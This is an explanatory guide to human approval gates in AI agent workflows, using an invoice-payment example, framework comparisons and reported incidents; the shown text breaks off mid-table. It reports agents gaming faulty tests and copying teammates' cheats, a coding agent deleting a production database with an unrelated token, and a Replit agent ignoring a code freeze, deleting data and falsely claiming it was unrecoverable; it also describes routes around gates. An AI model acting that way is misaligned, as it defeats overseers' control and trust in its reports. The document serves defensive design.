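Agents that share a record of their work can also pick up bad methods from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told the agent to stop and report if it could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

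Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its agents cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams with a shared record, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat. The system automatically accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the shared record with its label, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it (34%) also cheated. It is hard to tell how much of this came from seeing the cheat. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, which suggests a large effect, but in a different experiment 44% of agents cheated with no accepted cheat in the record. Telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted also raised cheating.

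The clearer experiments changed only the label on a cheat. Nearly all agents copied it when it was marked as accepted, and most still copied it when it was marked as rejected. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that the accepted label works as permission, and that rejecting the code removes that permission but still lets other agents see how to pass the test.

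Something similar could happen with invoices. Suppose an agent changes an invoice amount to match the purchase order, because the next check only compares those two numbers. A reviewer notices and blocks the payment. If the rejected attempt stays in the shared state, agents working on other invoices can read how it passed the check. The designer could keep the attempt in the audit log but remove it from the data that agents read. Vaid names removal as a question for future research, so we can't assume it works.

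How much warnings from honest agents helped depended on when and where they appeared. A message in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84 when the record did not label the cheat. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. A note in the record instead of the chat made almost no difference.

The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, though, and cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did. Every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass, which puts more pressure on the agent than processing an ordinary invoice would.

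Cheating spread less from one task to the next when the second task began in a new conversation. Among agents exposed to an accepted cheat in the record for their first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though its record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Using a separate conversation for each invoice also prevents self-conditioning. It would probably keep one bad shortcut from affecting the rest of the batch, provided the new agent cannot read the old one's work elsewhere.

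## How an approval step pauses and resumes a workflow

On the canvas, a check before the payment adds a box between steps five and six. The software behind that box has to pause the run, keep its data for hours or days, ask the right person to approve the payment, and then send exactly what that person approved. Any of these tasks can fail while the diagram still shows an approval step.

### One payment, from proposal to answer

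Suppose the workflow has matched an invoice to its supplier and purchase order, and proposes to pay 4,200 euros to the account in the supplier register. In an agent version, the model would put the same values into a call to the payment tool. The proposal must be this exact because if the finance manager approves only "pay the supplier" and a later step fills in the amount, nobody has approved the amount.

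Next, the framework stores the run and stops. In LangGraph, a developer does this by calling the `interrupt` function inside a node. LangChain explains that LangGraph then saves the shared state, passes the application the information for the reviewer, and waits indefinitely. In production, LangGraph needs storage that survives a restart, such as a database. It also needs a thread ID, which labels the run, and the application has to provide the same ID to resume it. A new ID starts an empty thread, so the manager's approval would go to a run that doesn't contain the invoice.

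The application then sends the manager a request. AWS advises developers to include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the run. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* adds that the reviewer should know what happens if they refuse or don't answer. For the invoice, the request should include the amount and account, the original document, the purchase order, and the date it expires.

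Default settings may give the reviewer little information. In *Building Your Own Secure AI Workflows*, McGarrigle (2026) built an email assistant in n8n during a workshop. The first approval request showed only that the agent wanted to call the email tool. He declined it and rewrote the approval message to include the email's recipient, subject and text.

When the manager answers, the system has to check that the manager is allowed to approve the payment. Cloudflare's *Run Workflows* treats the approver's name as extra data that the application sends with the approval, so the application has to check the login and the permission itself. Red Hat's *Configure nodes in workflow visualizer* describes built-in rules that let administrators and people with an explicit approval permission approve, but also anyone who is allowed to run the workflow. A company that wants a second person to approve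 each payment would have to restrict who can run the workflow.

Elastic, which sells search and monitoring software, lets a reviewer approve through a link in Slack without signing in. Each link works once and soon expires, but anyone who has it can use it. Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows* therefore warns against using these links for destructive or hard-to-reverse actions, which would include the payment. A sample in the company's article on remediation can also lose track of the approver, because it posts "Approved by" followed by whatever the reviewer typed in the notes field.

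After a valid answer, the run resumes, goes back for a revision, or ends. A rejection doesn't always end the run. In Cloudflare's system, a rejection raises an error, which stops the workflow unless the developer's code catches it. In Elastic's, the approval step finishes successfully whether the reviewer approves or rejects. Elastic tells designers to add a condition that checks the answer, because otherwise the next step runs even after a rejection.

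### Five implementations compared

The details vary considerably across LangGraph and four other products. n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* describes a review step for individual tool calls. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* covers `waitForApproval`, a function for workflows written in code. GitLab's *Flow Registry Framework v1* documents an approval component in a product still in beta. Oracle has a Human Approval node in its visual builder for agents.

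| Product | What the gate stops | What the reviewer sees | Changes to the action | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The run, inside a node or a tool | Data that the developer selects | The reviewer can edit it | The run waits indefinitely |
| n8n | A tool call, and the run with it | The tool's name and values, if the designer includes them | Approve or deny only | With a time limit, n8n's approval nodes let the run continue without a decision |
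| Cloudflare | The whole workflow | A screen that the developer builds | Approve or reject only | The developer sets a time limit and handles its expiry |
| GitLab | The whole flow | A message with three buttons | The reviewer can send feedback for a revision | GitLab plans time limits as a later addition |
| Oracle | The whole workflow | A message by chat or email | The reviewer can request a change | The email version resumes after a set time |

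All five systems stop the run for approval, but they attach the approval step to different things. n8n attaches it to a tool, while Oracle puts it at one point in the workflow, so it covers only the runs that pass through that point. In LangGraph, a developer can put the pause at a point in the workflow or inside a tool, such as one that makes payments. Cloudflare and GitLab also offer separate approval for individual tool calls.

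A direct edit saves time because a manager using LangGraph could correct 42,000 to 4,200 and let the run continue, but nobody then checks what the manager typed. LangChain lets developers define the expected form of an answer. If they define it as a typed class, LangGraph rejects a word in a number field but would still accept 420 typed for 4,200. If they supply a plain JSON description instead, LangGraph passes it on for display and doesn't enforce it.

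n8n and GitLab send corrections back to the agent, which makes a new proposal. This is slower, and the agent may not follow the correction. In the workshop, McGarrigle typed a request for an email with Markdown formatting, which denied the pending call. The second draft ignored the request, and he approved it anyway. That did no harm in a test email, but a manager who has asked for a new amount needs to compare the two versions.

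Oracle lets the designer limit the number of revision rounds. After the last round, the workflow stops waiting, so the designer has to send that outcome to a person or end the run. A designer can also leave an outcome unhandled in GitLab's approval component. It accepts three answers, approve, reject and modify, and if the router has rules only for the first two, it sends "modify" along the default route. If that route leads to the payment, the workflow releases the uncorrected payment when a manager asks for a correction. GitLab recommends a default route that ends the flow.

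Flow designers in GitLab also have to switch on two display settings. Without them, the request doesn't appear in the session view, and nobody knows that the flow is waiting for a response.

### Payments that run twice

When a LangGraph run resumes, it restarts the interrupted node from its first line, and any code before the pause runs again. This is easy to overlook in a node that handles several invoices:

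```python
def pay_batch(state):
    for invoice in state["invoices"]:
        answer = interrupt(invoice)
        if answer == "approve":
            bank.pay(invoice)
```

The manager approves invoice A, the node pays it, and the loop pauses at invoice B. When the manager approves B, the node restarts from the beginning. LangGraph supplies the stored answer for A, so the code pays A a second time before it pays B and pauses at C. After the third approval, the company has paid A three times, B twice and C once, although the manager approved each invoice only once. For n invoices, the code makes n(n + 1)/2 payments, or 55 for a batch of ten.

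LangGraph matches stored answers to pauses by their order, so a second problem arises if the order changes. Suppose a reviewer has to answer two questions in the same node, "Is this the right supplier?" and then "Pay 4,200 euros?". If the node skips the supplier question when it runs again, perhaps because someone has updated the register in the meantime, LangGraph uses the reviewer's "yes" to the supplier as the answer to the payment question.

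LangChain recommends putting external actions after the pause, and in separate nodes where possible. In the invoice workflow, one node would request approval and the next would make the payment, with each run handling one invoice. This prevents the repeated payments in the batch example, because a finished node doesn't run again when a later one resumes.

If the server crashes just after the bank has accepted the order, the payment step runs again, as it does when a confirmation is lost, and the manager's approval still counts. Cloudflare's *Rules of Workflows* advises developers to make every step safe to repeat, and gives the example of a workflow that charges customers.

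The usual way to prevent duplicate payments is an idempotency key, a unique code that the workflow sends with the payment order. The bank or payment service stores the code with the result. If a second order arrives with the same code, the service returns the first result and moves no money.

The workflow has to create the key before the first attempt and save it with the approval request. If the node generates a new random key each time it starts, the bank will treat a retry as a separate order. The invoice number alone is a poor key because a company may legitimately pay one invoice in two instalments. The identifier of the approval request works better because it refers to one decision about one payment. The receiving service has to support such keys and store them for longer than any retry could take. If it doesn't, the payment step should look for an existing payment before sending another,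 and a person should handle the unclear cases.

### Approving one payment and sending another

Suppose the request goes out on Friday and the manager approves it on Monday. Over the weekend, the supplier has sent a credit note, or a colleague has paid the invoice by hand. The saved state still holds Friday's information, and the resumed run would use it to make the payment. LangChain advises developers to reread prices, stock levels or policies after a long wait, immediately before the action.

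If something relevant has changed, the workflow should send a new approval request. The manager approved 4,200 euros, so even a smaller payment of 3,900 euros needs one. So does a changed bank account, which could be a sign of fraud. Elastic's article on remediation calls for a deadline on every request, after which the workflow refuses to act. In its example, the whole run has a 30-minute limit because evidence about a faulty server goes out of date quickly.

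Even when no outside fact has changed, the action can differ from the approved one if the model rewrites the payment values after approval, or if the manager approved the model's summary instead of the values themselves. A summary might give the right supplier and amount while the tool call contains a different account number. The workflow should therefore build the approval request from the stored values and execute those same values, without another model call in between. In n8n's review step, an approved tool likewise runs with the input that the reviewer could see.

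The details a reviewer sees depend on the message template. In the workshop, McGarrigle wanted a calendar request to show a readable date but at first selected the event's title instead. A similar mistake in an invoice template could show the net amount while the tool pays the gross amount. n8n describes the values available to the template as those the AI is trying to use, so if the designer takes the bank account from the register and lets the model fill in only the amount, the request may omit the account unless the designer adds it.

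Some toolkits let one approval cover later actions too. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has an optional "trust" answer that approves a tool for the rest of the session, after which the toolkit no longer assesses the risk of that tool's individual calls. This seems reasonable for a tool that reads files, but with a payment tool, approving a 200-euro bill this way would also approve every later payment in the session.

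### When nobody answers

If a manager is on holiday and doesn't respond to an approval request, the software has to treat this as a third outcome, separate from approval and rejection. According to n8n, when the time limit on an approval node expires, the workflow continues "with no approval data attached". In a payment workflow, the condition the designer wrote for the next step then determines whether the company pays.

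If the workflow checks whether the manager rejected the request, a rejection goes to the clerk and everything else, including an unanswered request, goes to payment. Checking whether the manager approved it keeps unanswered requests from being paid. n8n recommends checking first whether there is an answer and then whether it is yes or no, which gives three branches.

The same mistake can occur in code. Cloudflare's simplest example waits up to seven days for approval of an expense, then logs the approver's name and processes the expense without checking whether an answer came. A second example on the same page stops if the answer is empty. If an expired wait returns an empty answer, as the second example assumes, the first would process an expense that nobody approved. According to the tutorial *Workflow steps and waits*, Cloudflare's more general `waitForEvent` function raises an error when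 the wait expires, which would stop the run. Developers can let a test request expire to see what happens before relying on either behaviour.

Temporal's *Approval Pattern* shows that the effect of an expired wait can vary even within one product. In Temporal, a framework for long-running programs, an expired wait returns "false" in TypeScript and raises an error in Python. If the developer doesn't handle the timeout, the TypeScript workflow continues to the next line, while the Python workflow at least fails.

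Some frameworks deliberately offer the option to treat no response as approval. Agno's *HITL Timeout Example* lists three settings for an expired request: approve, skip the step, or cancel the workflow. GitLab's plan for its approval node, *Approval Human In The Loop Node (HITL)*, includes an option to proceed as if approved, although the default is to cancel. Automatic approval may suit a draft that somebody will read later, but it lets a payment through unreviewed when a manager doesn't respond in time.

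In other products, a request is not approved when time runs out. Red Hat's approval node denies an expired request, but requests expire only if someone sets a time limit. Elastic's current approval step fails after 24 hours by default. AWS describes blocking the operation as the typical safe fallback after escalation.

Refusal can also cost money, since the supplier may charge for late payment. A reminder and a deputy reduce that cost without weakening the approval requirement. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. The deputy should receive the same request and evidence, and if the deputy doesn't respond either, the request should be refused. Elastic recommends that teams with more than a few pending requests keep a list of them with their age and owner, because paused runs otherwise accumulate unnoticed.

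### Routes around the gate

An approval step on one tool doesn't cover another tool with the same effect. McGarrigle put separate reviews on sending emails and on replying to them, since both reach people outside. If only sending required review, the agent could still write without review to anyone whose message it could answer. The same applies to "pay now" and "schedule a payment" in the invoice workflow.

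Settings can also let a workflow skip the approval step. In GitLab, the author of a flow can list tools that don't need approval, and whoever starts the flow can exempt tools for that run. If every tool called in a step is exempt, the flow doesn't pause. A reviewer who reads only the flow's file would see the approval requirement but miss any exemptions added when the flow was started.

Code that catches all errors can disable an approval step in LangGraph. LangGraph pauses a workflow by raising a special error that its own engine catches. Developers often wrap risky code in a block that catches all errors, so that one failure doesn't stop the program. If the pause is inside such a block, the block catches the special error before it reaches the engine, and the workflow doesn't pause. If the code then continues to the payment step, it makes the payment without approval.

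### A rule in the prompt and a gate

The simplest form of approval is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "Always ask the manager before paying." This often works, but the model reads that sentence as one piece of text among many, along with the invoice, the emails and its own earlier output. It may misjudge whether the rule applies, or act on a line in an email claiming that the manager has already agreed. In Vaid's main experiments, most agents copied a cheat that had been accepted, even though their instructions forbade it.

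n8n offers both kinds of control, and on the canvas they can look alike. A designer can give an agent a chat tool that sends a message and waits for a reply. The agent decides when to use it, so a payment can go ahead without any question. With a review step on the payment tool, n8n intercepts the call itself, and the model has no say in whether the review takes place.

The prompt is still useful once the gate exists. n8n advises designers to tell the agent which tools need approval and what to do if a call is refused, since the agent might otherwise keep retrying it. McGarrigle also told his agent that a person would review each call, because a cautious model otherwise asks for permission in the chat and the user has to approve the same call twice.

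An approval gate inside the workflow protects only the routes its designer thought of. The company can cover the rest by storing the bank credential (the password or key the bank requires) in a small, separate payment service that sends a payment only when it finds a valid approval. The agent and the invoice workflow never receive the credential, so an agent that skips the gate or uses a general web-request tool to contact the bank directly lacks the credential needed to make a payment.

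Keeping a credential out of a workflow's file protects it less than denying the workflow access to it. Elastic stores passwords in a central connector, so exporting the workflow's file doesn't leak them, but a step can still use a password by naming the connector. In n8n, credentials belong to projects, and McGarrigle's first test failed because his project had no access to a credential that the node showed as selected. A company could use this restriction to keep the bank credential in a project that contains only the payment service.

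Another method is to issue a temporary credential after each approval. It should be valid for only one payment, with a fixed amount and recipient. A general banking key, even one that expires after ten minutes, would let an agent approved to pay 200 euros send 42,000 instead.

### A sound gate in pseudocode

The following sketch puts these safeguards together. "Require" means that the function stops without paying if the condition is false.

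```text
request_payment(invoice):
    action = supplier, account, amount, currency, invoice number
    facts  = amount still owed, supplier status, registered account
    save request: new id, action, facts, requester, deadline, "pending"
    show the saved action and the original invoice to the approver
    stop the run

decide(id, answer, login):
    r = load request id
    require login.user may approve r.action
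    require login.user is not r.requester
    require answer is "approved" or "rejected"
    require now is before r.deadline
    change r.status from "pending" to answer, once only
    record login.user and the time

pay(id):                    # only this service holds the bank credential
    r = load request id
    if the bank already has a payment with key id: return its result
    require r.status is "approved" and now is before r.deadline
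    require current facts match r.facts
    send r.action to the bank with idempotency key id
```

The `pay` function accepts only a request's identifier, not an amount, so the service can pay only what the approver saw. If the manager wants a different amount, the workflow creates a new request with a new identifier. An unanswered request stays "pending" and can't be paid, whatever the workflow does after the deadline.

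A status can change only once, so if two people answer at the same moment, only one answer takes effect. Elastic's resume links also accept the first response and reject later ones. The service searches for an existing payment before it checks the deadline because the server might crash after the bank has accepted the order and restart a day later. In that case, the service should report the completed payment, not an expired request.

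A colleague could still pay the invoice by hand in the moment between comparing the facts and sending the order. The company can prevent this by routing manual payments through the same service, which locks the invoice while it pays. The sketch also assumes that nobody can edit a saved request. Anyone who can write to the table of requests can change 4,200 to 42,000 after the approval, so the workflow and its agents should be able to create requests but not alter them.

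A developer can test such a gate against a simulated bank. The bank should receive nothing if the developer calls `pay` without an approval, lets a request expire, changes the supplier's account during the wait, or approves as the requester. If the developer stops the server just after the bank accepts a payment, the bank should end up with only that one payment, however often the run restarts.

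## Which steps to check, and whether by person or program

Even a sound approval gate takes a reviewer's time and delays the run, so a company has to decide which steps need one. In two incidents, coding agents deleted live databases, and the people involved published detailed accounts that help with this decision.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how the company lost the production database that held its customers' live data. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

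An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging (test) environment. When it found a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete volumes. In nine seconds, a single request removed the production database and, as far as Crane could tell, every recent backup.

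The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replies that Railway does offer tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that its process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. On either account, an agent working on a test system had enough access to delete live data.

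A token that only worked for domains would have blocked the request. A delay before deletion would also have helped. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but deletions through its API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

An approval gate might have stopped the deletion too, but only if the request had included a description of the volume. The agent's command identified it by a code beginning "3d2c42fb" and did not mention production. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Such explanations are weak evidence of why a model acted as it did, but a reviewer who saw only that code could easily have made the same guess.

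### A code freeze that existed only in the instructions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an app with the AI agent on Replit, a coding platform. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody may change the software. Tom's Hardware quotes one of his directives: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." According to SaaStr, the agent received eleven such warnings in capital letters. It still deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

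The agent then wrote, falsely, that nobody could restore the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes, and SaaStr got its data back.

SaaStr had not realised that development and production shared one database. The write access the agent needed for its ordinary work therefore covered the live records. Separate databases, which Replit announced within 72 hours, would have prevented the loss, as would read-only access during the freeze. Replit also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything, though SaaStr doubts that this enforces a freeze.

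The data was recoverable in both cases, but neither Crane nor Lemkin knew that at the time. A company should therefore treat an action as irreversible unless it has tested a way to undo it. Nobody had asked either agent to delete anything, so a list of the steps each task required would not have included a deletion. When an agent chooses its own actions, the designer has to consider everything the agent's credentials allow.

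### Criteria for a check

The two incidents suggest five questions to ask about any step.

| Question | Pay a supplier | File a document | Delete a production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company undo it? | Only if the recipient returns the money | Yes | Only from a backup it has tested |
| How much harm can one error do? | Up to the full amount | A few minutes of searching | The business may stop |
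| How likely is an error? | It depends on the five steps before | It depends on the same steps | Hard to estimate, because deletions are rare |
| Could a reviewer see the error? | Yes, with the original invoice | Yes, by opening the file | Only if the request names the database |
| What does waiting cost? | Little before the due date | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

A workflow can file documents without prior review, because anyone who notices a misplaced file can move it. Deleting a production database always needs review first, since it happens so rarely that spending a few minutes on each review adds little delay.

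Workflow designers can easily overlook whether a reviewer could see the error. If the finance manager sees only the extracted fields, 42,000 euros looks as plausible as 4,200, and the approval step adds a delay and records an approver's name but gives little protection. If the reviewer couldn't recognise an error even with the original document, a program or a narrower permission is the better safeguard.

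### When a gate pays for itself

A gate is worth having when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of review and delay:

p × d × L > c + w

Here p is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, d is the share of wrong actions the reviewer stops, and L is the loss from one wrong action. The review costs c, and the wait costs w.

Suppose that 1% of proposed payments in the invoice workflow are wrong and that the manager catches 70% of these. When a wrong payment goes out, the company loses half the money and spends another 50 euros on staff time. A review takes three minutes at 40 euros an hour, or 2 euros, and the delay costs 1 euro on average.

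| Payment | Loss if it is wrong | Expected loss prevented | Cost of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 euros | 150 euros | 1.05 euros | 3 euros |
| 760 euros | 430 euros | 3.01 euros | 3 euros |
| 4,200 euros | 2,150 euros | 15.05 euros | 3 euros |
| 42,000 euros | 21,050 euros | 147.35 euros | 3 euros |

With these numbers, the company should review payments above about 760 euros and let smaller ones through. The limit depends heavily on the error rate. If a program first catches 80% of the wrong payments, only 0.2% of those that reach the manager are wrong, and the limit rises to about 4,190 euros. The true limit is probably higher still, because the program removes the easy errors and the manager may catch fewer than 70% of the rest. The company should therefore install cheap automatic checks first and then calculate where it still needs a person to review payments.

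The company has to measure p and d on its own invoices. The next section covers how much reviewers' catch rates vary. The formula also considers only the average loss. A company that could not survive losing 500,000 euros should review a payment of that size even if an error is extremely unlikely.

### Four places for a review

ITmedia (2026) presents a scheme by the research firm Gartner that places human review before an action, during a task when the agent stops to ask for guidance on something unclear, before an output is released, or on a sample of finished cases. GitLab argues for an earlier review, of the plan.

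| Placement | What a person reviews | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On the plan | The intended steps and what counts as a good result | The agent may do something that was not in the plan |
| Before an action | One exact payment, email or deletion | Every case waits for a person |
| Before release | A finished letter or report | Other steps may already have used the output |
| Sampling afterwards | A share of finished cases | The harm has already happened |

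GitLab reasons that an agent's finished code already reflects decisions about approach and scope, so a reviewer at that point can find mistakes in the code but will rarely overturn a bad plan. This is plausible, though GitLab gives no measurements. In the invoice workflow, the plan is the fixed graph, which needs only one review.

Plan review would probably not have saved PocketOS's database. A sensible plan for the staging task would not have mentioned deleting a volume, and the agent decided to delete one only when it hit an obstacle. If an agent can change its approach mid-task, approving its plan prevents such damage only if other software blocks actions outside the plan.

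Gartner recommends approval before an action only where a wrong action would be worse than the delay, which is a looser version of the formula above. It recommends review before release only where the workflow can reliably hold the output back. For example, a payment notice can wait in a drafts folder, but a figure in a shared ledger may end up in the cash report before anyone has looked at it.

Sampling provides the error rate that the formula needs. If a clerk checks 300 randomly chosen payments against the original invoices and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. At a 1% error rate, a sample that size would contain at least one error about 95% of the time. The sample must include payments that passed without review, or the company won't learn how often those are wrong.

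### Triggers

A gate that stops only some runs needs a condition that triggers it. The triggers Gartner lists are the size of the impact, the topic, an attempt to exceed a permission, the model's reported uncertainty, and random selection for sampling.

The simplest check for payments is an amount limit, above which a manager must approve the payment. This catches the most expensive misread amounts. For example, if the workflow reads a 420-euro bill as 4,200 euros, the payment goes to the manager. If it reads 4,200 as 420, the payment goes through, but the supplier will ask for the rest. The limit doesn't catch a small payment to the wrong account, or ten 700-euro payments to the same supplier in one day. A daily limit on the total paid to each supplier would catch the ten payments.

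Topic triggers send certain matters to a person regardless of the amount or the model's confidence. Gartner's examples include customer complaints, legal questions and regulated advice. The invoice workflow should have a topic trigger for changed bank details. A program can detect such changes by comparing account numbers, but deciding whether an email is a complaint takes a model, which can get it wrong.

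An agent's attempt to exceed a permission limit is a warning even if it fails. If an agent on a staging task tries to delete a production volume, it has left its task, and someone should find out. This requires software that checks each action against the limit and blocks violations. Lemkin's freeze was also a permission limit, but it existed only as text in a conversation.

### Can a model's confidence serve as a trigger?

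The cost rule can also be written in terms of confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive that an agent should hand a decision to a person when its estimated chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of review / cost of an error)

For the 4,200-euro payment, the limit is 1 − 3/2,150, or 99.86%. This assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer catches only 70% of errors, the limit is 99.80%. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 is too coarse to represent either value. Reported confidence would have to be extremely accurate to justify skipping the review of a large payment, and the available evidence suggests that it is far from accurate enough.

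*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on difficult research questions. The models used a search tool and gave a confidence score at every step. AUROC measures how well these scores separated successful runs from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores at the end of a run had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal tested, including these scores, had an AUROC above 0.60.

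The researchers attribute this largely to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once in 87% of runs, so an earlier score often referred to an approach it later dropped. Halfway scores were better on command-line tasks, where early actions alter the system and make it harder to change course, at between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. An invoice workflow should therefore ask for confidence after matching is complete, just before payment.

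The scores were also much too high. Halfway through, the models reported 77% confidence on average, but they succeeded in only 31% of runs. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports confidence above actual success for all three methods it tested. It recommends using such scores to rank cases, and treating them as probabilities only after they are corrected against real outcomes.

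The useful figures for a company that wants to rank cases are the share of errors a limit catches and the share of correct cases it flags. Li and colleagues flagged every finished run with confidence below 90%, which caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. But about 62% of all their runs failed, and by a rough calculation the limit flagged 17% of the successful ones. If it worked equally well on 1,000 invoices, ten of them wrong, the manager would receive about 175, including seven or eight of the wrong ones.

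The manager could use that to decide which invoices to review first, but it would be a poor reason to skip the other 825. If every invoice were for 4,200 euros, reviewing those 825 would cost about 2,500 euros and prevent another 3,600 euros in losses. If every invoice were for 200 euros, reviewing them would cost ten times the losses prevented.

Models also differ in when they escalate decisions to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals and hotel bookings, told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each case, and asked whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the rule was about 53% accurate, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was 91% accurate. A company that replaced one model with the other could sharply change how many cases reach its staff without editing the workflow.

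Instructions about costs helped some models. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as escalating and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. A fine-tuned model made almost no mistakes when the prompt stated the accuracy, but was right about 84% of the time when it didn't. A company that has measured the accuracy can use an ordinary program, rather than a model, to compare it with the limit and make the decision.

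Most of these models are small or no longer current, and newer ones may judge themselves better. Training can also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models for confidence that matched the outcome, and their early confidence scores became useful. The agents mainly learned to predict which tasks they would fail, not which attempts at the same task would fail. For now, it seems safest to add a review when confidence is low, but never to skip one that the amount or topic requires, even when confidence is high.

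### Automatic checks and the errors they miss

Programs can check every run at almost no cost, and they don't get tired. Each kind of check covers only certain errors.

| Automatic check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format validation | A sentence in the amount field | 42,000 in place of 4,200 |
| Reconciliation with a second source | An amount above the purchase order | A correct amount sent to the wrong account |
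| Spending and loop limits | Two agents that keep calling each other | One wrong payment below the limit |
| Dry run | A command that would delete 1,206 records instead of one | A change between the rehearsal and the real run |
| Second model as judge | A letter that promises a date found nowhere in the records | A mistake that both models make |

Format validation is worth having because it uses few resources and stops malformed data early, but it doesn't show whether a value is true. Reconciliation against a second source can show this if that source is independent. An error in reading the invoice can't affect the purchase order, which was created earlier, but it would carry over into the ledger, which copies the extracted amount. Reconciliation can check only what the second source contains, so the workflow also needs the supplier register to check the account number and the payment history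 to find duplicates.

A cap on model calls would have ended the loop behind the $47,000 bill early. In another case, which Chen and colleagues mention, the coding agent Devin had no condition for giving up and kept trying for over a day to finish a deployment it could not complete. But a company has to set its limits above the volume of its busiest legitimate day, so a fair number of wrong payments can still go through without reaching them.

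In a dry run, the software works out what an action would do without doing it. Railway has such a feature for people, who can review changes before they take effect. PocketOS's agent bypassed it by sending its request directly to the API. A dry run protects only if the real action can't happen without it. It also can't predict everything an outside service will do, such as a bank rejecting a payment or charging a fee.

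### A second model as judge

A model judge can assess things that ordinary programs can't, such as whether a letter is polite or whether a summary leaves out an important condition. But the judge may make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) explains why a model is likely to miss errors made by another model in the same family. The two models were trained on similar data and have similar gaps, so a GPT judge may give high marks to a medical text with an error that GPT models tend not to detect.

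Using a model from another company doesn't solve the problem, because models from different companies often make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At error rates of about 8%, when one model is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

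The researchers convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation of their errors. For the three frontier judges, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone, so a company gains little by paying for three such judges. Errors were much less correlated between frontier models and small open models, at 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached as a group of three.

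Part of this overlap could come from difficult cases or doubtful labels. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the small models, and the correlation among frontier judges barely changed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge model. It could not determine whether the cause was shared training, the wording of the criteria or disagreement among the human raters.

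Asking a model to check its own work is weaker still. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something with a stated property and then judge whether it had that property. In a medical test, the models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of the errors that physicians had confirmed. This correlation across ten models doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it does suggest that a model's agreement with itself is poor evidence that it is right.

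This suggests giving the judge different evidence, such as an image of the original invoice, and not just choosing a different model. The company can test the judge on old invoices that contain known errors. If the judge catches 18 of 20 errors, the company has a rough value for d, and it can give its human reviewers the same invoices for comparison.

### Five gates in one system

*CURATE* (Cutler, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with review at almost every stage. A scientist describes a computation in ordinary language, and several agents design the workflow, find or write the code, and run it. The prototype, which uses LangGraph and Claude Opus 4.8, has nine stages that include five approval gates. The researchers tried it in six experiments.

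| Gate | What the person reviews | Experiments with a revision here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outline of the steps in plain language | 2 |
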